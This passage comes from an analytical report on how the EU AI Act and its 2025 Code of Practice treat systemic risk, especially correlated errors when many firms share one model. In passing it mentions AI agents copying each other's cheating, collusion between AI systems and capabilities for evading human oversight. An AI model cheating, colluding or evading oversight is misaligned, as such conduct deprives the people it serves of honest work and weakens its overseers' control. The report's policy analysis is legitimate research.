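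No mass exploitation had been reported by late October. SC Media UK reported that, by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Four days later, Whittaker wrote that operators had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. The headline of Ferreira's 4 November article says the exploit "ravages servers", which appears to conflict with those reports. By December, Irei was asking whether the security field had overreacted. The flaws prompted mass patching worldwide, according to Kerner (2026) in *PHP2Shell explained*. As with bank rescues, it is difficult to judge whether the response was excessive, because nobody knows how many servers attackers would have taken over without it.

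PHP2Shell is good evidence that a model's capabilities and a shared component can make each other more dangerous. The shared flaw was in ordinary software and the AI worked as intended, so PHP2Shell is not evidence that AI systems fail together.

### Has a shared AI error caused large harm?

Nobody appears to have traced a large harm to many separate AI systems making the same error because they shared a model. The audits measured shared failures without measuring the damage, and the big outages came from faults in ordinary software.

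The nearest case is probably a commercial algorithm that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The harm nationally may well have been large, but the researchers studied patients at one hospital and did not count how many people elsewhere went without care.

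The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against sudden failures than against slow ones. If a shared model stopped working or began to produce nonsense, thousands of customers would notice within hours, as they did with CrowdStrike. But when a model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the error is hard to notice, because the employer never finds out how she would have performed and she sees only her own results.

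The hiring data show how large an error could stay hidden. The average position received 2,404 applications, and the vendor's models rejected 41.8% of them, or about 1,005. Chance alone would make that number vary by about 24 (one standard deviation) from one group of applicants to the next. If a faulty update wrongly rejected an extra 1% of applicants, also about 24 people, an employer looking at one position could not tell. Across all 4.2 million applications, the same fault would cause about 42,000 wrong rejections, over 40 times the standard deviation of the total. The vendor could see that something had changed, though it would still have to rule out a weaker set of applicants.

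Pooled figures can also hide problems at individual positions. US regulators look for possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's. Across all pymetrics positions, Black applicants' selection rate passed this test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a statistically significant breach at 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Auditors need data on each position to detect large errors that affect a few jobs, as well as pooled data to detect small errors that affect everyone.

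Public agencies are poorly placed to do either. Bommasani and colleagues note that US agencies collect workforce data as anonymous totals, which can't show whether several employers rejected the same person. Discrimination law also limits the agencies to traits such as race, sex and age, and people rejected everywhere may not share any of these. Market concentration isn't a reliable measure of such rejections, because one vendor's models can produce different results and different vendors' models can produce the same ones. The researchers could study pymetrics only because the company chose to give them its data, and they worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share theirs.

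Firms often know little about the AI they buy. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because outside suppliers had built it. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 survey, only about half of the firms that answered the full questionnaire said they monitored their AI systems continuously. A legal duty to report serious incidents is of limited use for errors of this kind, because a firm can't report a failure it hasn't recognised, and a firm that finds one bad decision can't see that its competitors made the same one.

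## The text and drafting history of the AI Act

Firms can't report shared errors they can't see, so someone else would have to look for them. Whether the AI Act's rules on systemic risk give anyone that job depends mainly on the one-sentence definition in Article 3(65). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, changed neither this definition nor the provisions that determine which models count as systemic-risk models.

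### The definition phrase by phrase

The definition of systemic risk in the European Commission's *Article 3* first requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This ties the risk to the frontier, because Article 3(64) measures those capabilities against the most advanced models. The financial definitions have no equivalent requirement. Kaufman and Scott, for example, don't make a bank's sophistication a condition for calling its failure systemic.

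The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This clearly echoes financial law, as the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board also refers to harm to the internal market. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the phrase may come from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its market. They object that AI can do grave harm, such as to democratic debate, with little measurable effect on trade. They would therefore read "market" broadly, as a space that the law shapes and where fundamental rights apply, though they concede that the wording doesn't settle the matter.

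This dispute matters little for the weapons and hiring examples. A biological attack would disrupt the market. A shared hiring model that rejects good applicants keeps people out of jobs that suit them, which is also an economic effect, although the formal models of hiring do not establish whether it is large enough to be "significant".

The impact on the market can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Reach roughly corresponds to a bank's size and links to other institutions, which regulators score. The harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the Commission can treat help with weapons as a systemic risk before any attack has happened.

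Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A flaw in a model passes down to the products built on it and then to their users. This resembles contagion, in which a failed bank's losses pass to the banks that lent to it, but it is closer to common exposure because the firms building on the model may have no dealings with each other.

The hiring example fits the definition's last phrase better than the weapons example does. A flaw in a general-purpose model could pass to several vendors' screening tools, then to hundreds of employers and their applicants. A malicious group using a chatbot doesn't need such a chain, so the weapons example fits only in the sense that a dangerous capability passes to every product that uses the model. But Hacker and colleagues treat the parts of the definition as cumulative. On their reading, a risk that spreads down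 the value chain still falls outside the definition if it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

The value chain also leaves out one kind of correlated failure. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. Those mistakes don't travel down any one provider's value chain, and no provider could find them by examining only its own model.

### Capabilities "or an impact equivalent"

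Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and Article 51 determines which models carry the extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can qualify. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if benchmarks or other suitable tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a figure the Commission can change as technology develops.

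A provider whose model meets this condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This option supports Hacker and colleagues' view that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. They give the example of a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails.

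The second route, Article 51(1)(b), gives the Commission more discretion. It can designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The wording is ambiguous because point (a) sets out capabilities but no separate measure of impact. On a broad reading, a model with modest capabilities qualifies if it affects the market as much as a frontier model does. On a narrow reading, impact is only further evidence that a model is among the most advanced.

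The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, support both readings. Under Recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which favours the broad reading. But the same sentence also supports the narrow reading, because it starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

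Recital 110 is similarly mixed. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* page states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", and its examples include both major accidents and discriminatory content. The end of the recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* page reproduces, mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. This is the closest the Act comes to Schwarcz's definition of systemic risk in finance. But recitals only help interpret the articles and can't override them, and Article 3(65) doesn't mention a chain reaction.

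Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output. The fifth covers test results, autonomy and access to tools. Only the last two, the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered end users, concern how widely people use it.

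The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It sets no figure for end users. The presumption applies to only one of the annex's seven criteria for designation, and the annex doesn't weight them, so the European Commission could decline to designate a model with 50,000 business users. The Commission has stated that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which suggests that it sees designation at least partly as a way to catch capable models below the compute threshold.

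These criteria are also a poor measure of correlated failure. Ten thousand firms might have access to a model but use it for unrelated minor tasks, so a flaw would do little concentrated damage. In the pymetrics data, more people than expected were rejected everywhere, even though there were only 156 employers, less than 2% of the number in Annex XIII. The applicants might count as end users, but Annex XIII gives no figure for how many end users would be enough. A better indicator would measure how many decisions of the same kind depend on one model and how easily firms could switch to another, much as the Basel Committee's score for banks includes substitutability.

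The Commission could probably add such an indicator without a new law. Article 52 lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects within three months. But a delegated act couldn't change the definition in Article 3(65).

### What happened to the tier for systems used at scale

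The two criteria on users are what remains of a broader idea from the negotiations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how lawmakers came to regulate general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use and asked model suppliers only to cooperate. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, the Council agreed to extend some duties to general-purpose AI, but a provider could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for requirements on all foundation models.

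None of these versions had a separate class of models with systemic risk. In the autumn of 2023, Spain, which led the talks for the member states, proposed basic rules for all foundation models, stricter rules for very capable ones, and a separate tier for general-purpose AI systems used at scale. Whether a system fell into the last tier would have depended on how many people and businesses used it, even if its underlying model was not especially capable.

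By 7 December 2023, the day before the political agreement, the separate tier had been dropped. A leaked compromise text, on which Kutterer bases her analysis, had a single upper class of models with systemic risk. It required the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and let the Commission consider the number of users when designating a model. It already included the presumption at 10,000 business users but set no threshold for end users.

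The figure of 10,000 probably comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Kutterer notes that the agreement borrowed from that law. White & Case (2022) lists 10,000 active business users, along with 45 million monthly end users, as signs that a platform is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. There, the number is evidence that businesses depend on the platform, because a business that loses access to it loses customers. The AI Act counts the registered businesses to which a model is available, whether or not they rely on it.

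Under a separate tier, wide use would have been enough to trigger duties, but in the final text the number of users is only one consideration in a decision that the Commission may never make. The shift from systems to models also matters, because employers buy a hiring product, which is a system, while the systemic-risk rules apply only to the model underneath. Carey sees a blind spot here, since the harm occurs in systems, which may escape meaningful oversight unless they fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

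This history is weak evidence about correlated failure, because negotiators who wanted a tier for widely used systems may have been thinking of market power or of the number of people a bad product could hurt. The drafts do show that lawmakers had a version that separated scale from capability and chose one that joined the two. Kutterer identified the fit between systemic risk and highly capable models as a problem within weeks of the agreement.

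### Three readings of "specific"

Even if the Commission designated a model because of its reach, the provider's duty would be to assess and reduce systemic risks as Article 3(65) defines them. The provider could argue that correlated failure falls outside this duty because it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Whether that argument holds depends largely on what "specific" means, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible readings.

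On the strictest reading, a whole category of risk, such as help with biological weapons, would have to be absent from less advanced models to count. This would exclude almost everything, even the weapons example, because older models can already give some help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

On another reading, a risk is specific to advanced models if it is significantly higher for them than for less advanced ones. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and an older model raises the yearly probability of such an attack by 1 in 100,000, while a frontier model raises it by 1 in 1,000. The older model adds one expected death a year and the frontier model adds 100, so the risk counts as specific to the frontier model even though both models pose it.

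On the broadest reading, the most advanced models must have the capability behind a systemic risk, but other models may have it too. Writing and understanding text would then qualify, as would the risks that come with these abilities, including large-scale discrimination and false information.

The table shows how each reading applies to the two examples. It covers only the word "specific", on the assumption that the model is general-purpose and meets the rest of the definition.

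| What "specific" refers to | Weapons example | Hiring example with an older model | Hiring example with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of risk | Outside, since older models also give some help | Outside | Outside |
| Level of risk | Inside, if the frontier model helps significantly more | Outside | Inside only if the frontier model makes the risk significantly greater |
| Capability present in advanced models | Inside | Inside | Inside |

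Hacker and colleagues would prefer the generous reading but conclude that the one about levels prevails. It matches the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, where systemic risk grows with capability and so comes in degrees. They cite paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) against the generous reading. As they interpret these paragraphs, the Commission assumes that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models and don't include generic abilities such as producing text. Article 51 fits this view, since benchmarks and a compute threshold would make little sense as tests for abilities that nearly every general-purpose model has. The Code of Practice also describes capabilities narrowly.

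Their conclusion seems right, though the guidelines are the weakest support for it because they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The argument from Article 51 is stronger because it rests on the Act itself.

If "specific" is read as a matter of levels, the risk of models helping with weapons would stop being specific to the frontier once cheap older models helped as much as frontier models do, even though more people could then get that help. Hacker and colleagues describe a related problem with classification, in which a model loses its place among the most advanced when better ones appear, although it is as dangerous as before. They propose that the Act define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and set out separately which providers have to act on it. Lawmakers could still spare small companies or concentrate on the largest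 models, without implying that other models are harmless.

One of their examples of serious harm from ordinary models is software that turns photographs of people into fake nude images. The 2026 amendments addressed this with a ban instead. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that are intended to make such images without consent, or that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards, however advanced the underlying model is. Lawmakers could treat a form of correlated failure in the same way, but only after identifying it.

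### Whether shared errors could count as specific to capability

If the reading about levels is correct, the best argument for including correlated failure in the definition is that models' errors seem to grow more alike as the models become more capable. More people would then get the same wrong answer, so the risk might be significantly higher at the frontier.

However, better models also make fewer errors. Suppose ten employers share a single verdict on a fraction r of applicants and judge the rest independently. The chance that all ten wrongly reject a good applicant is then roughly r times the error rate, because ten independent errors almost never coincide. With older models that wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and an r of 0.3, the chance is 6%. With newer models that wrongly reject 5% and an r of 0.6, it is 3%, so the risk halves even though the correlation doubles.

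In this example, the risk would rise only if r grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank. The error rate fell to a quarter, so r would have to more than quadruple, to above 1.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. The argument could work if r started very low or accuracy improved only slightly. But the evidence that similarity rises with capability is moderate at best and comes from models that are now old, so nobody can show that either condition holds for frontier models.

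The argument is stronger when it accounts for scale. If the newer models screen 400,000 good applicants instead of 100,000, the number rejected everywhere rises from 6,000 to 12,000, even though the rate is lower. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination. They find mixed evidence on model size and bias, with some studies showing less explicit bias in larger models and others more implicit bias. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

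One objection is that popularity isn't a capability. Article 3(65) mentions reach separately, as one way a risk can affect the market. If wide use were also enough to make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, the first phrase of the definition would exclude very few risks from any popular frontier model. Hacker and colleagues are more doubtful about false information from language models, because better models produce it less often. They see only "a narrow road" to counting it as a systemic risk, based on how convincing an advanced model's mistakes can be. Correlated failure is more like false information than discrimination, since it also depends on errors that become rarer as models improve.

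The argument is strongest when people hand over decisions because a model is so capable. If firms let a frontier model act without human approval because it is so reliable, its remaining errors take effect unchecked in many places at once. Firms wouldn't have let a weaker model act this way. A provider could reasonably be asked to assess that risk under the Act as it stands. The argument doesn't apply to the original hiring example, in which the shared model is old and ordinary.

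### ESM3 and the limits on model-level hazard

The definition covers model-level hazard better, but not completely, because these rules apply only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein-design models that may fall outside the rules. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

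Such tools help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but they might also help someone design a pathogen. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgements are qualitative and weren't tested by experiment. They also cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, and acknowledge that obtaining materials and a laboratory remains hard. It is still unclear how dangerous ESM3 is, but the Act's rules on systemic risk were written for this sort of danger.

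It is doubtful whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict structures and functions, and improve existing designs. These tasks are all in protein biology, and the Act doesn't specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough.

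The Commission's guidelines give an indicative test for a general-purpose AI model, which is that its training used more than 10^23 operations and that it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include those trained specifically for chess, weather or physical systems.

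Qureshi and colleagues find some support in the Act for the opposite view. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 model meets that threshold. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs, which they take as a sign that lawmakers had biological risk in mind. That is plausible, but language models can also read and write biological sequences, so the example would make sense even if the Act excludes specialised models.

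Qureshi and colleagues also state that training the smallest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the figure in the guidelines. This seems to be a mistake. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of data). With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, that gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the guidelines' figure. The same rule gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so the reported number is probably for that version. If so, the freely available version meets neither part of the Commission's test, and dropping the language requirement wouldn't be enough to make it qualify.

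Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is for the Commission to accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model and designate it under Article 51(1)(b), preferably while revising its guidelines. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls, although this wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU. A more thorough remedy would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model based on Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose.

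Such an amendment would be slow and would apply well beyond biology. Because Annex XIII includes the number of business users, the Commission could also consider a specialised hiring model if enough employers had access to it. The provider's duties would still be limited to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, unless lawmakers also changed Article 3(65).

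## The 2025 Code of Practice

The AI Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the method largely open. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a five-step method. Under the final text of July 2025, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories identify a model's systemic risks, write scenarios for them, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they aren't. Signatories must complete the whole process at least once before they place a model on the market.

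The weapons example fits this process without modification. The process doesn't cover the original hiring example, because the chapter doesn't apply to an ordinary older model. Suppose instead that five makers of hiring software build on one frontier model and that 300 employers use their products. The model misjudges certain good applicants, so all 300 employers reject them.

### Which risks a signatory must identify

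Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The weapons example falls under the CBRN risk, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A provider must assess this risk even if it believes its model is harmless, although a harmless model should pass the later steps easily.

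For any other risk, the signatory lists those that could stem from the model and be systemic, analyses their characteristics, and decides which are systemic. The list must draw on examples in Appendix 1, which include risks to non-discrimination, economic security and critical infrastructure. The hiring example could be listed as a risk to non-discrimination or to economic security, but it fits neither well. The people a shared model misjudges need not have the same race or sex, and the job-market models suggest that total employment may not change.

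Signatories must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel. If the AI Office published evidence that frontier models wrongly reject the same applicants, every signatory would have to consider it. Publishing such evidence is probably the most practical way to bring correlated failure into the process without changing the Code.

A risk on the first list must also qualify as systemic. Appendix 1 repeats three "essential characteristics" from the Act's definition, the first of which is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider in the hiring example could argue that the risk doesn't meet this criterion because an older model would cause the same shared rejections. The provider makes the initial judgement, but it must describe its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report. If it decides that the risk isn't systemic, the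 remaining steps don't apply to the hiring example.

### How Appendix 1 combines the two meanings

Appendix 1 contains elements of both meanings of systemic risk. The table sorts the main ones.

| Part of Appendix 1 | Closer to model-level hazard | Closer to correlated ecosystem risk |
|---|---|---|
| Essential characteristics | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Impact can spread at scale across the value chain |
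| Contributing characteristics | Risk grows with capability; a few actors or events can do disproportionate harm | Risk grows with reach; it can compound or cascade |
| Sources of risk | Fourteen capabilities, such as those for weapons, cyberattacks and evading human oversight | Numbers of business and end users; interactions with other AI systems; collusion, mis-coordination or conflict between them |
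| Specified risks | All four | None |

The contributing characteristics and sources in the right-hand column inform the assessment but don't make a risk systemic by themselves. They are relevant to real problems. Collusion between AI systems, for instance, is close to what Vaid found when agents copied each other's cheating. But a risk could grow with reach, set off chain reactions and affect thousands of firms, and still fall outside the process because it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. A weapons risk can qualify without many users or any interaction between AI systems.

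The Code lists a risk's growth with model capability only as a contributing characteristic, separate from the essential one. This suggests that its drafters took "specific" to mean more than that a risk grows as models improve.

Most of the ecosystem entries concern contagion rather than common exposure. Interaction, collusion and mis-coordination all require contact between AI systems. Two models that never interact but make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data match none of these entries. The number of users is relevant to common exposure, but only to the signatory's own model. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the systemic risk of many institutions relying on one model from that of several models failing together. Appendix 1 gives signatories a reason to consider the first risk, but touches on the second mainly where the models interact.

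### Scenarios and analysis

Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for each risk the signatory has identified. In the weapons example, a small group with some laboratory training might use the model to overcome technical obstacles and release a known pathogen. In the hiring example, an update might change how the model judges career breaks, so that 300 employers begin to turn away parents who are returning to work. The provider has to write the second scenario only if it has already accepted that the risk is systemic. The Code also lets the provider decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

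Under Commitment 3, signatories gather general information about the risk, test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the model after release. Providers have established ways to do much of this for weapons risks. Experts can try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials can compare people with and without access to it, as in the trial where novices attempted virus-related laboratory tasks.

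The hiring example is harder to analyse from inside one company. The provider could test its model on a set of CVs to estimate how often it misjudges good applicants. It could also copy the set-up of the hiring products, since the Code requires tests to match the expected use. But the severity of the harm depends on whether a rejected applicant can find an employer that doesn't use the model, and the provider may not know how many employers depend on it through the five software makers. The Code requires the provider to document how others build the model into their products only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

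### No duty to compare errors across providers

The chapter does not require signatories to measure how far their models' errors overlap with those of other providers' models, though a few provisions come close. Signatories can use market analyses to gather general information, but this is one of several suggested methods, and the Code's example concerns the capabilities of other models. Signatories must also consider serious incidents that involve similar models, so an incident caused by a competitor's model might require other providers to update their Model Reports.

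Each Model Report must also describe any use of the model to oversee or evaluate other models. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do, but the Code doesn't require the provider to check whether its model shares errors with the models it evaluates.

Comparing test scores wouldn't answer the question either, because two models with the same score might share all their errors or none. Measuring this overlap would be fairly easy. Fifteen providers with one model each would form only 105 pairs, and a single set of questions would cover them all. The AI Office or outside researchers could measure it for any publicly sold model without the providers' help, much as Kim and colleagues did with leaderboard records. Finding out which firms use which model for which decisions would be much harder.

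### Why the decision on acceptable risk matters most

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Measure 4.1 governs how the signatory makes that decision, and so has more practical effect than any list of risks to consider.

For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must set measurable *risk tiers* defined by model capabilities. The definitions may also include the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For any other systemic risk, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

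Capability tiers work well for the weapons example. The first tier might cover models that help no more than a search engine does, the second models that help people with basic training make a known weapon, and the third models that help experts make a new one. Testers can try to place a model on this scale, and the provider can decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires.

In the hiring example, the risk can change greatly while the model's capabilities stay the same. Suppose a good applicant applies to three employers. The frontier model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants and always gives the same applicant the same result. Any other tool makes errors at the same rate, but independently.

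| Employers using the frontier model | Chance that all three wrongly reject the applicant |
|---|---|
| One | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% |
| Two | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Three | 5% |

The chance of being rejected everywhere rises 400-fold between the first row and the last, but the model stays in the same capability tier. A more useful criterion would be the share of job applications in a country that depend on one model. The Code allows a criterion based on use through its exception for risks outside the four specified ones, but a provider would apply it only after deciding that the risk was systemic, that capability tiers were unsuitable and that this was the right alternative.

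For the four specified risks, measures of use can only supplement the capability tiers. That makes sense for weapons, because one group of users is enough to cause a catastrophe. It is less convincing for cyber offence, because the number of websites at risk from the PHP flaws depended heavily on how many ran the same software.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) points out in its guide to the chapter that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. But each provider judges only the risk from its own model, and the chapter doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the combined risk from all the models on the market is acceptable.

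### Reducing the risk and reporting incidents

If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take appropriate measures before going ahead, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model. It must then assess the model again. Commitment 5 gives examples of safeguards, most of which suit the weapons case. Providers can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what people ask it, or limit access to vetted users.

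Most of these measures would do little about shared hiring errors, because nobody is misusing the model, but a few could be adapted. The Code suggests expanding access to new models gradually. Doing the same with updates could limit the damage from a faulty one, if a few of the 300 employers received it before the rest. This would also have helped CrowdStrike's customers. The provider could also give the software makers a tool for checking whether their products reject the same people.

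The Code's list also includes techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents. These might slow the spread of bad behaviour between agents, but they wouldn't make anyone less dependent on one model. The most direct remedy would be for some of the employers to switch to a model that makes different errors, but the provider has little commercial reason to recommend that.

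Reporting rules apply after release. A signatory has two days to report that its model led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report an infringement of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If a shared model went offline for several hours and then recovered, the outage might not qualify as such a disruption, even if many services stopped at once. The 15-day rule could cover unlawful discrimination in hiring, but the deadline starts only when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may never happen if each rejection looks like an ordinary decision.

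### When similarity earns lighter duties

Appendix 2 relaxes some duties for a model that resembles one already considered safe. The provider first chooses a *safe reference model*. It must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed the full assessment. The provider must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

For a given systemic risk, a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

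- The provider foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on tests of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, to expect a material increase in the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given systemic risk needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the Model Report updates that the Code requires every six months for the provider's most capable models.

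This is reasonable for the weapons example. If the reference model can't help anyone make a weapon, a similar model that is no more capable probably can't either, and two such models on the market are hardly more dangerous than one.

The research on monoculture suggests the opposite conclusion about similarity. The Code doesn't discuss this conflict, which is inferred here from comparing Appendix 2 with that research. Suppose ten employers are split evenly between two models that each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If the models' errors are independent, all ten employers reject a good applicant 0.25% of the time. If the second model's provider then replaces it with one that makes the same errors as the first, the figure rises to 5%. The new model is as accurate as the old one, so the increase comes entirely from its similarity to the first.

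The conflict is limited because Appendix 2 compares capabilities, and models with similar scores can still make different mistakes. The relief also applies to one risk at a time, so a provider that had identified correlated failure as a systemic risk would have to ask whether another similar model made that risk materially worse. Lighter paperwork is also probably a minor consideration when a company decides what kind of model to build.

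An earlier version, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), rewarded similarity more directly. It let providers reuse earlier risk analysis only for models derived directly from a safe original, for example by compressing or fine-tuning it. Such models are likely to share many of the original's errors. The drafters feared that a broad definition of similar models "would potentially open a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism. The final text still dropped the requirement that one model derive from the other. This made it easier for providers to reuse earlier analysis, which is a concern for hazard from a single model, but it also removed the special advantage for derived models.

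One mistaken judgement about a reference model could affect the assessment of every model that relies on it. Several companies could rely on the same reference model if its developer has made it openly available and they have all the information needed to assess it themselves. If a reference model loses its safe status, a provider relying on it has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

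### How the drafts changed

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code from autumn 2024, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Over three drafts and a final version, the list of compulsory risks shrank and capabilities took on a larger role in the acceptance decision.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
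| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory, if illegal | Compulsory, if illegal | One of the other risks for "potential consideration" | An example to draw on when listing other risks |
| Closest mention of homogenization or concentration | Homogenisation of knowledge, as a possible result of manipulation | Reliance on a small number of models, as an additional risk | Financial system stability, as one of the other risks | Concentration of power and economic security, as examples |
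| Basis for risk tiers | Severity of capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | Capabilities, scenarios, expected harm, or scale and type of use | Capabilities, tendencies, harm, scenarios or risk estimates | Capabilities, with other metrics as a supplement |

The first draft's mention of homogenisation concerned what people know and believe, so it had little to do with the same applicants being rejected everywhere. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came much closer to the hiring example. Its entry on discrimination covered the widespread use of models in important automated decisions, as well as models that pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products. Its additional risks included single points of failure caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". This is the clearest description of correlated ecosystem risk in any version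 of the Code, but neither of the later versions kept it. The final text's "concentration of power" is a different idea, because concentrated power and errors shared among a company's customers can each occur without the other.

The second draft also listed the considerations used to choose risks, including whether a model provider could meaningfully assess them. By that standard, correlated failure is a poor candidate, because a provider can test its own model but can't see how the rest of the market depends on it. This is a good reason not to give providers the whole task of assessing correlated failure, but it doesn't mean the task should be dropped.

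In March 2025, Oliver and colleagues explained that they had narrowed the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the risks they removed serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act or other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better. That is plausible for discrimination by a single hiring product, which the Act's high-risk rules will cover from December 2027. It is less plausible for errors that many products share, because those rules apply to each system separately.

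The same draft made shared dependence harder to detect. It removed a duty to document the number of business and end users, which the AI Office would need to designate a model because of its reach. The drafters reasoned that the Act didn't require this and that companies selling access to their models probably kept such records anyway. They also dropped requirements to collect information about downstream products through licences and to make risk tiers comparable across companies where possible. Each change gave providers more flexibility, but together they left the AI Office with less information about the whole market.

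The March draft addressed contagion more strongly than the final text does. It would have required larger companies to share evaluation tools where necessary, partly because a malfunction in one AI system might set off a chain reaction in others. The final text only acknowledges the advantages of sharing such methods, in its introductory recitals.

The drafters almost certainly knew about the research on monoculture. Rishi Bommasani, lead author on several of the main studies, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, though not of the groups responsible for the Safety and Security chapter.

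### The chairs' explanation and the dispute over fundamental rights

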